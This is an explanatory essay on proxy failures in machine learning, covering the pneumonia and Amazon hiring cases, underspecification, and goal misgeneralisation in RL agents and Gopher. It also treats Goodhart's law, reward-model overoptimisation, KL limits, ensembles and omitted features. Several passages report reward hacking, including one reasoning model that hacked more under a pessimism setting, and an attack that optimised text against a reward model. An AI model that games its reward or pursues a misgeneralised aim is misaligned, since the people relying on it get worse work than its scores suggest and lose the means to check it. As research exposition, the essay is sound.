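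The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AU-ROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Logistic regression is a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. The team knew ways to deal with the asthma pattern in a neural network, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data. It chose logistic regression anyway, because nobody could tell what other such patterns the networks had learned.

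Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of those patients with a method that is both readable and accurate. If *p* is the probability that a patient dies, the model has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve fitted to one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is fitted to a pair of inputs. Because the prediction is a sum, a doctor can look at one curve at a time and see how much it adds to a patient's risk. An increase of 1 in the sum multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Readability did not lower the model's score here. Its AU-ROC was 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest (a less readable method that combines many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

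In the curves, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that the 1990s rules had not covered chest pain, so the earlier team had no warning of that pattern. The curves also showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because staff entered zero for any normal reading.

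An expert can repair such a model by flattening the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Training centres every curve on an average of zero, so removing one does not shift the average risk score. But an expert can't tell from the records how high the redrawn curve should go, because so few asthmatics went without intensive care. The method also gets harder as models gain terms. The pneumonia model had 56, while a second model in the same paper, for hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000, and the researchers examined only the most influential ones for three patients.

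A *monotonicity constraint* builds an expert's knowledge into training by allowing only models whose predicted risk never falls as a chosen input rises. Caruana uses one on age because the original risk curve dropped for patients over 100. The constraint can make the model worse if the expert's belief is wrong. The drop was probably noise, but Caruana and colleagues mention that people who live past 100 may have unusual genes that help them survive. A constraint also leaves in place any misleading pattern that runs in the expected direction, such as the same curve's jump at about 86, which is perhaps there because doctors treat patients over 85 differently.

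### Traces of past decisions

In 2014, Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described the project for Reuters, citing five anonymous people familiar with it. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models looked for about 50,000 terms in résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

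Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that software looking for résumés like those in its training data will almost certainly reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce. The objection to such a pattern is moral and legal, so no accuracy test will reveal the problem.

Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but its staff knew that this did not stop the models from discriminating in other ways. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team, both because of the bias and because the models recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

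An invented example shows why deleting an input often fails. A company had 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 800 men and 200 women, and hired 30% of the men and 10% of the women. Half of the men and a fifth of the women used the word "executed" in their résumés. Within each sex, the word made no difference to the chance of being hired. Overall, though, the company hired 124 of the 440 people who used the word (28%) and 136 of the 560 who did not (24%), so a model trained without the applicants' sex gives the word a positive weight. Dozens of such words together can reveal an applicant's sex almost as well as the deleted column did.

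The same thing happens with real data. The law-school model that Coston tested did not use race as an input, yet its predictions correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with the first-year grades it was supposed to predict (0.22). In a version trained to hide race, the correlation with race was weaker, but the correlation with passing the bar exam also fell, from 0.29 to 0.14. Another version, trained to hide gender, correlated slightly more with race (0.43) than the original did.

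Deleting inputs can also make a model harder to repair. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated input and retraining changes the curves in their model. Deleting asthma from the data might have shifted part of its effect to the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease, where a doctor would be less likely to notice it. Editing the asthma curve after training avoids this.

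### Models that tie on the score and differ in use

Recognising hospitals raised the pneumonia networks' scores on the held-back images. In other cases, a model that uses a shortcut scores the same as one that doesn't. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data. Which one a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that training starts from.

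An epidemic is a simple example of the problem. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ, so early in the outbreak cases grow at the rate β − γ. If the observed growth rate is 0.2 a day, then β = 0.3 with γ = 0.1 fits the early data, and so does β = 0.7 with γ = 0.5. The first pair implies that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second implies less than 5%. Counting the early cases more accurately would not show which pair is right.

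D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in much larger models. They trained sets of near-identical models that scored equally well on held-out data, then tested them in other conditions. The models differed in how well they read eye scans from an unfamiliar type of camera, how well they classified skin conditions on different types of skin, and how much their predictions from medical records depended on the timing of lab tests.

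These comparisons are *stress tests*. A data scientist can break results down by subgroup, try data that differ from the training set in a known way, or change one detail that should not matter and see whether the prediction changes. For the support desk, this could mean changing a customer's fluent English to halting English while keeping the fault the same. A stress test can only reveal a difference that somebody thought to test, so two models that tie on every available test may still differ on a new one.

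### Agents that learn a different aim from the reward

Underspecification has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, which trains a system, called an agent, to take actions that earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles.

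This is *goal misgeneralisation*. The "goal" is what the agent's behaviour appears to aim at, which may differ from the designer's goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes it in terms that match underspecification. Two settings of a model's parameters both score well in training but behave differently later, and which one training produces depends on the method's built-in tendencies and on chance. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favour either.

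Sometimes the right aim is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training levels hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered, so a designer who cared would have had to include levels that separated the two.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake without any further training. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with ten worked examples in which the model's replies requested the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. Given "6 + 2", Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but in every example a question came before the answer.

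A capable agent with the wrong aim can do worse than an incompetent one. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earned points by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When its partner took the wrong order instead, the agent kept following it even as its score fell well below zero. Acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that common improvements, such as better planning, can make this worse because they help the agent pursue the wrong aim more effectively.

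The main remedy is to vary what happens during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. The original levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end. The practitioner has to work out which things always occur together in training and separate them, which is much harder in tasks more complex than CoinRun.

Training a model to resist misleading associations can also make it worse on ordinary cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) further trained two fairly small models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on sets that contained between 0% and 100% of the available examples of misleading associations, then tested them on types of association that were not in the training set. The more examples the models had seen, the better they did on these new types and the worse they did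 on ordinary images. They may have been relying on shortcuts to answer the ordinary questions.

### Choosing among models that tie

When several models are about equally accurate, a team can pick the one that does best on something else it cares about, such as readability (as in the pneumonia study), performance at another hospital, or accuracy for the group that the model serves worst. Fairness criteria can conflict, so somebody has to decide which one to use before comparing the models.

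The second criterion is also a proxy, and noise can mislead anyone who selects on it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for removing shortcuts from image classifiers, and chose among the corrected models by their average accuracy across groups on validation data. This worked on a simple dataset of squares. On a harder dataset, every corrected model did significantly worse on the final test than its validation score had suggested. The likely cause was that the validation data included very few images from the smallest groups, in one case only two. If 40 models each have an even chance of getting each image right, about ten will get both right by luck, and the model selected will be one of those.

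Collecting more examples from small groups is the best protection. Coston also advises listing all candidate models, including any adjusted for fairness, before testing any of them, and making the test stricter as the list grows. The law-school study made four comparisons, so the usual 5% threshold became 1.25% for the strongest result, about 1.7% for the next, and so on.

Breaking results down by group is only possible if somebody has recorded the groups. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, offers a way to find the affected examples without group labels. A fully trained model classifies the images that fit a shortcut by one shared rule but fits each exception more or less individually, so a small change to an image is much more likely to flip the model's prediction if the image is an exception. Kumar applies the same change to every training image, notes which predictions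 flip, and gives those images more influence when retraining.

Kumar tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the method used the true groups. However, the method needs data with some exceptions to the pattern, and a dataset like the original CoinRun levels, where the coin was always at the end, would have none.

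Some software estimates a model's accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail on datasets whose subgroups come from a strong shortcut. They did much better on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, when the researchers looked at one type of object at a time, which involves no strong shortcut. The average rank correlation between estimated and true performance was then between 0.64 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A team that suspects a shortcut will therefore still need to label some examples from the setting where it plans to use the model.

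## How hard a measure can be optimised before it misleads

Because of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the candidate with the highest score is usually worse than its score suggests. Whether it is still better than what the team had before depends on how the errors are distributed and how hard the team selects.

We can write M = G + error and model optimisation as drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest M. The candidates might be reply templates, chatbot answers or trained models. A larger n means more optimisation pressure. Most training adjusts one model in small steps instead, but it also moves towards whatever raises M, and the effect of picking the best of n candidates is much easier to calculate.

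### When errors are modest

Suppose G and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum M then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average, so the winner's M is on average 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. G and the error contribute equally to the spread of M, so each accounts for half of the winner's score on average, which makes the winner's average G about 1.77.

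| Candidates | Winner's M | Winner's G | G if the team could select on G itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The score overstates the goal by 1.77 points with 100 candidates and by 2.72 with 10,000. The goal still rises with each row of the table, so a team that stopped at 100 because the score was inflated would give up almost a full point of G.

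Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal variables with averages of zero:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

A team that knows roughly how noisy its measure is can mark down the winner's score before promising results. The gains from choosing among more candidates also slow quickly. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the highest of n standard normal draws grows roughly like √(2 ln n).

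The correlation between M and G is 0.71 among all candidates, 0.30 among the top 1% by M, and 0.22 among the top 0.01%. Selecting on M would still have been the right thing to do, although someone who looked only at the best-scoring candidates could fairly conclude that M had almost ceased to be a good measure, to use Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law.

### Rare, huge errors

Now suppose the support desk scores reply templates by logged closures, and one template in a thousand triggers a software fault that logs the same closure repeatedly. The fault adds hundreds to millions of points and is unrelated to how good the template is. Everything else stays as before.

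If no candidate is faulty, the result is the same as in the first table. If any candidate is faulty, a faulty one wins, and its G averages about 0.

| Candidates | Chance that none is faulty | Winner's average G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00 |

Performance on the goal peaks when the team tests around 150 candidates. By 10,000, the template the team selects is no better than one picked at random.

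Errors like these are *heavy-tailed*: extreme values are rare, but much less rare than under a normal distribution. (Formally, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential.) If G and the error are both standard normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a G of 5 and an error of 5 as from a G of 0 and an error of 10. If the error's probability density instead falls off like 1/x⁴, the combination with the error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score therefore usually comes from one very large error, and it gives almost no information about G.

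Selecting too strongly on M can lower G even when the two are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated a case in which G was spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error in M was tiny but heavy-tailed, giving a correlation of about 0.99999. As selection on M became stronger, the average G first rose, then fell back to 0.5, the same as picking at random.

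El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for such cases, which is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. A correlation of 0.9 would allow keeping only the top half or so, and 0.99 the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few data scientists have a proxy that good, and many keep far less than 1%. The rule is too strict when errors are normally distributed, because then no amount of selection does harm. It is also too strict for some heavy-tailed goals. In one of their examples with such a goal, the goal began to fall only when selection reached about one candidate in four million.

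### Four outcomes, and errors that depend on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort these cases by what happens as selection gets stronger and stronger.

| Outcome | What happens to M and G | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | M and G stay correlated among the selected, and G heads for its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, independent error with a light tail |
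| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but G still heads for its maximum | Normal goal and normal error |
| Weak | G stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | G falls to its minimum | The largest errors go to the worst candidates |

The faulty templates are a weak case because G returns to the average and goes no lower. The strong outcome in a case like this requires the error to depend on the goal. That could happen at the support desk if the worst templates made customers repeatedly reopen and abandon the same ticket, with each attempt logging another closure.

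Dependence does not always matter so much. If G and the error are jointly normal with covariance c, the average G among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is roughly

m × (Var(G) + c) / Var(M)

With Var(G) = 1 and Var(error) = 0.25, that is 0.80m when c is zero, 0.70m when c is 0.3 and 1.08m when c is −0.3. The numerator of the fraction is the covariance between M and G. So as long as G and the error are jointly normal, a proxy that correlates positively with the goal stays useful no matter how hard it is selected on.

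Outside the normal case, dependence between G and the error can reverse the result. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome, G can't go below zero, and large errors are more likely when G is lower. Once the threshold is high, doubling it divides the average G by 4 if the error's density falls off like 1/x³, and by 8 if it falls off like 1/x⁴. The thinner tail reduces the average G more because an extreme error then requires a candidate with an even lower G.

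A proxy can also mislead when its error has light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a proxy that is exactly right for every candidate whose G is below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The error averages zero at every level of G, but very high scores come almost entirely from candidates in the middle range, because only their scores can be raised by error. Selecting for very high scores therefore passes over the candidates with the highest G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a case in which the error has the same average and variance at every level of G, and selection still pushes G down without limit.

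A data scientist who checks a proxy's average error, or its correlation with the goal, on a random sample would miss all of this. They would learn more by having someone judge the highest-scoring items without seeing the scores.

### Measurements on reward models

The best measurements come from experiments on language models. A developer asks people which of two answers they prefer, then trains a *reward model* to predict their choices. Its score is the measure, M. The developer then either generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score (*best-of-n*) or uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

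Asking people to judge every answer would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as G. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

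They measured optimisation pressure by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the trained model π and the original model π₀ give to each answer y:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

It is zero if training changed nothing. For best-of-n, they used log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 8.2 for 10,000. With d for the square root of KL, these two curves fitted the large model's score:

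- best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the small reward model. In the best-of-n curve, G rises until d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using at most 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

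Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because G would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the goal, because whatever earns an answer an undeservedly high score also tends to make it worse. I think both explanations can be true if the unfamiliar answers are also the bad ones.

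More training data and larger reward models both raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but reached their peak at almost the same KL. Developers often add a penalty on KL to keep the trained model close to the original. Here the penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier, because it didn't raise G at any given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit chosen for one method doesn't suit the other.

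Training a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let K be the KL budget, N the number of comparisons (the paper calls it M), σ the standard deviation of G across answers, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A high p means that comparisons made for one prompt are informative about others. The average gain in G is then at most about

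σ√(2 min{K, log(pN)})

The formula combines two limits. A model that stays within K of the original can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The amount of data sets the other limit, because N comparisons involve at most 2N answers, of which about 2pN are relevant to any one prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so they can at most identify the best of those 2pN answers. The best of that many normal draws is about σ√(2 log(2pN)) above average. The exact bound has log(1 + 2pN) in place of log(pN).

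The lower of the two limits decides the result, so Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget K close to log(pN). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one gives the model more room to exploit errors without raising the best achievable result.

Extra data raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithm from 9.2 to 12.6 and the ceiling from 4.29σ to 5.02σ. That is an increase of about 17% for thirty times the data, and only if K grows to match. The increase is larger when prompts have little in common. With p = 0.001, the exact bound rises by about 45% over the same range.

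To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they generated up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average G at any value of n. A curve based on √(log N) accounted for 97–99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √N accounted for 80% and a straight line for 57%.

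Adding realistic noise that changed a third of the labels loosened the fit slightly, to about 95–96%. For the smallest proxy, log N without the square root fit about as well, so the experiment supports steeply diminishing returns more strongly than it supports this exact formula. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, and the experiment used no human labels.

Nobody knows p in practice, so a data scientist can't use the formula to calculate K, but it does suggest how to change K as the data grow. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to N. If a team with 5,000 comparisons finds from fresh human judgements that 16 answers per prompt works best, then 50,000 comparisons might justify trying about 160.

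### Where a KL limit fails

A limit on KL divergence keeps the trained model's probabilities near the original's, on the assumption that a small change in probabilities can produce only a small change in average score. This assumption is true for normally distributed scores, where raising the average by one standard deviation requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5. Kwa and colleagues prove that the assumption is false for heavy-tailed scores.

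Suppose the original model gives an answer scoring above t with probability 1/t³. A trained model could behave the same way 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give an answer scoring above 1,000. Its average score would rise by at least 1, while its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.013. If it instead gave an answer scoring above a million one time in a million, the average would still rise by at least 1, and the KL divergence would be about 0.00003. If the extreme scores are errors, people would see no improvement in the answers, yet any KL limit above zero would allow some model of this kind.

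Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary chatbot answers were roughly normally distributed. A search for text with extremely high scores found only modest ones. The answers it found were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. The search did not cover all possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

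A stronger search can itself make the scores heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports an attack that optimised text directly against a reward model. Under a KL penalty, the scores became heavy-tailed, and a separate reward model's rating of the answers rose, then fell. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, a related measure that can give more weight to large increases in the probability of rare answers, gave steadier results.

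Capping the score is simpler. In the faulty-template example, suppose the desk caps every score at 4 and picks at random among the templates that reach the cap. Of 10,000 templates, about 10 faulty ones and 23 sound ones would tie, and the winner's average G would be about 1.5 instead of 0. A cap is a bad idea when the goal itself has extreme values that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses if its reward were capped.

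### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how much disagreement counts

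If five reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, and all give another answer 3, the first answer has the higher mean, by 3.4 to 3. The second has the higher minimum, by 3 to 2. The second also ranks higher when answers are scored by the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5. It still scores 3, while the first answer's variance of 7.84 lowers its score to −0.52.

In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of five reward models improved the final result by about 30% over a single model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimisation, but the other two ways of combining them did not. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced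 performance.

These gains depend on the reward models making different mistakes. In the normal example with 10,000 candidates, averaging five reward models with fully independent errors would raise the winner's G from 2.72 to 3.52. If half of the error variance is common to all five, G reaches only 3.05, and adding more reward models could not raise it above 3.14. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a growing ensemble converges on the model that its average reward favours, including any bias that its members share.

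Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared mistakes in practice. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-back comparisons, but pairs from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, which is another case of underspecification. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs did better than those that varied only the later fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Neither kind of ensemble stopped summaries from becoming too short when the reward was for factual accuracy, or too long when it was for quality, because every member made the same mistake.

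Disagreement among an ensemble's members can also be a poor guide to error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier work by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its mistakes, perhaps because all its members came from one language model. Caution at one stage of training may also not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a reasoning model close to its starting point while it trained on fixed data led to more reward hacking when it later trained on its own new answers.

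### Stopping on fresh labels

Nobody can calculate the peak in advance, so a team has to look for it. The most direct way is to save the model at several points in training, have people compare each version's answers with the original model's, and stop when their preference for the new answers stops growing, even if M is still rising. This takes a fair number of labels, because even with 400 comparisons the margin of error on a win rate is about 5 percentage points either way, so a small decline will look like noise.

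A second reward model is a cheaper judge, but it also makes errors. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing models using language models as judges and rated the results with a larger judge. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned before each verdict, the story-writing model's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, so stopping at the peak would have kept a higher-rated model.

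In the same experiments, accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to choosing a judge. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on human-written stories, but judges that answered immediately produced writers with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some half-trained reasoning judges also worked better than the fully trained, more accurate ones. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a limited check with another large judge was inconclusive. A team choosing between judges would still benefit from running a short training trial with each and having people rate the results.

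A data scientist can also use fresh labels to train a new reward model on the language model's current answers. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final G. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. This result assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

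The labels have to be fresh because a validation set is a proxy too, and picking the model that scores best on it partly selects for luck, even when the set is large. Suppose a team compares 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 1,000 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points from chance alone. If the models' mistakes are independent, the winner will score about 83% but still be right only 80% of the time on new data. Similar models make similar mistakes, which shrinks the gap, but every further round of tuning on those examples widens it. The usual protection is a separate test set that the team uses only once, to score the winner after picking it.

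## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

A proxy measured without error can still mislead, because it may cover only part of the goal. The support desk's count of closed tickets, for example, may be accurate but leave out courtesy. How optimisation affects omitted features depends largely on whether they compete with the measured ones for the same resources.

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

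*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how the things an objective includes compete for resources with the things it leaves out. The state of the world is a list of features that people value, each with a lowest possible level. The goal G rises with every feature. The proxy M includes only some of the features and rises with those. All the features share limited resources, such as staff time, and raising any feature uses some of them up.

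"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the optimisation of the metric M settles at a final state, every feature that M omits ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose courtesy were still above its minimum at the end. The optimiser could then reduce courtesy a little, which would free some staff time without changing M. Staff could use that time to close more tickets, which would raise M, so M could not have been at its maximum.

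This result holds for any optimisation method and any weighting of the features in M, provided that every feature uses some resources and the optimiser can lower one feature without lowering the others. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a polite greeting that takes no staff time, or the accuracy of a troubleshooting guide if a more accurate guide also closes tickets faster.

Losing an omitted feature can even be the right outcome. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two features, x and y, where G = x + 2y, M = y and the limit is x + y ≤ 5. Maximising M gives x = 0 and y = 5. This also maximises G, because a unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much to G.

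More often, people want some of everything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system with four equally important features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety, and community well-being. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16, and M includes only revenue and engagement. If the optimiser shifts resources evenly from variety and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

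### When optimising the proxy beats doing nothing

Neth's main example shows how much the starting point matters. The true goal is G = x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Nobody can measure beauty, so the metric is M = x. Neither feature can go below zero, and together they must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before.

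The table shows an optimiser that starts at x = 3 and y = 3, uses up the spare resources first, and then cuts y only as far as it must.

| x (the proxy) | y | G = x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last step gives up a whole unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness.

Starting from x = 2 and y = 2, the same optimiser first raises G from 4 to 6 without changing y. G then falls to the same final value of about 4.25. Fully optimising the proxy is therefore slightly better than doing nothing here, but stopping at x = 4 would have been much better than either.

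The highest possible G is about 6.64, with x and y both at 3.32. Fully optimising the proxy gives a G about 2.4 lower, a gap Neth calls the ideal proxy loss. A team that would otherwise fully optimise the proxy should be willing to sacrifice up to that much G to find out what people really value and optimise that instead.

### Conditions under which the goal must fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition for harm based on a mathematical property called *compactness*. Roughly, it requires that, for any level of G, moving far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or takes G below that level. If this holds, optimising any proxy that omits something will eventually push G below any given level, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. In Neth's example, if y could fall to −10, full optimisation would raise x only from 4.25 to 4.32, while G would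 drop to about −5.7.

Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the outcome also depends heavily on how far the omitted feature can fall. His own example meets the condition, yet optimisation starting from x = 2 and y = 2 leaves people better off, because y can't go below zero. The condition is too strong because it excludes every goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, replacing G with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, doesn't change which states are better than others. The optimiser still ends in the same poor state, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

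He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state that is best for G, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Full optimisation of M then can't reach the best state, though it may still improve on the present.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Full optimisation of M then leaves people worse off than they started.

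In the example, Actual Balance holds at x = 3 and y = 3 but not at x = 2 and y = 2. The condition is nearly circular, since the theorem adds only that the omitted feature will reach its minimum. It is still useful, because a team can check it without putting numbers on G. The head of support could ask whether any closure rate, however high, would make up for solving no hard problems. If the answer is no, and the desk solves some hard problems now, Actual Balance holds.

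These results all describe optimisation that runs to its end, and they don't show how long that takes. In Neth's example, a university department counts publications. Its research may improve at first, before its members start sending journals many versions of the same paper.

### What each remedy requires someone to know

One remedy is to prevent the optimiser from changing anything the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with a suitable proxy, every gain in M is then a gain in G. If y stays at 3 in Neth's example, x can rise only to 3.58 and G never falls. But this remedy requires holding every omitted feature steady, including those that nobody has listed or can measure.

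Another option is to keep changing the proxy. At any moment, the designer can compare how much each feature would add to G per unit of resources, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call its *sensitivity*. At x = 4 and y = 2, a little more y adds four times as much to G as a little more x, so the designer should now optimise y instead. They prove that if the proxy always includes the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the optimiser leaves the others unchanged, the process converges on the best possible state.

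Neth replies that this requires the designer to be able to measure every feature and to know how each one affects G, and such a designer would have little need for a proxy. The proof also relies on the compactness condition. Updating the proxy without holding the other features steady can guarantee improvement only if the optimiser moves slowly compared with the updates and doesn't waste resources. An optimiser that might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x could do harm before the first update, so the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

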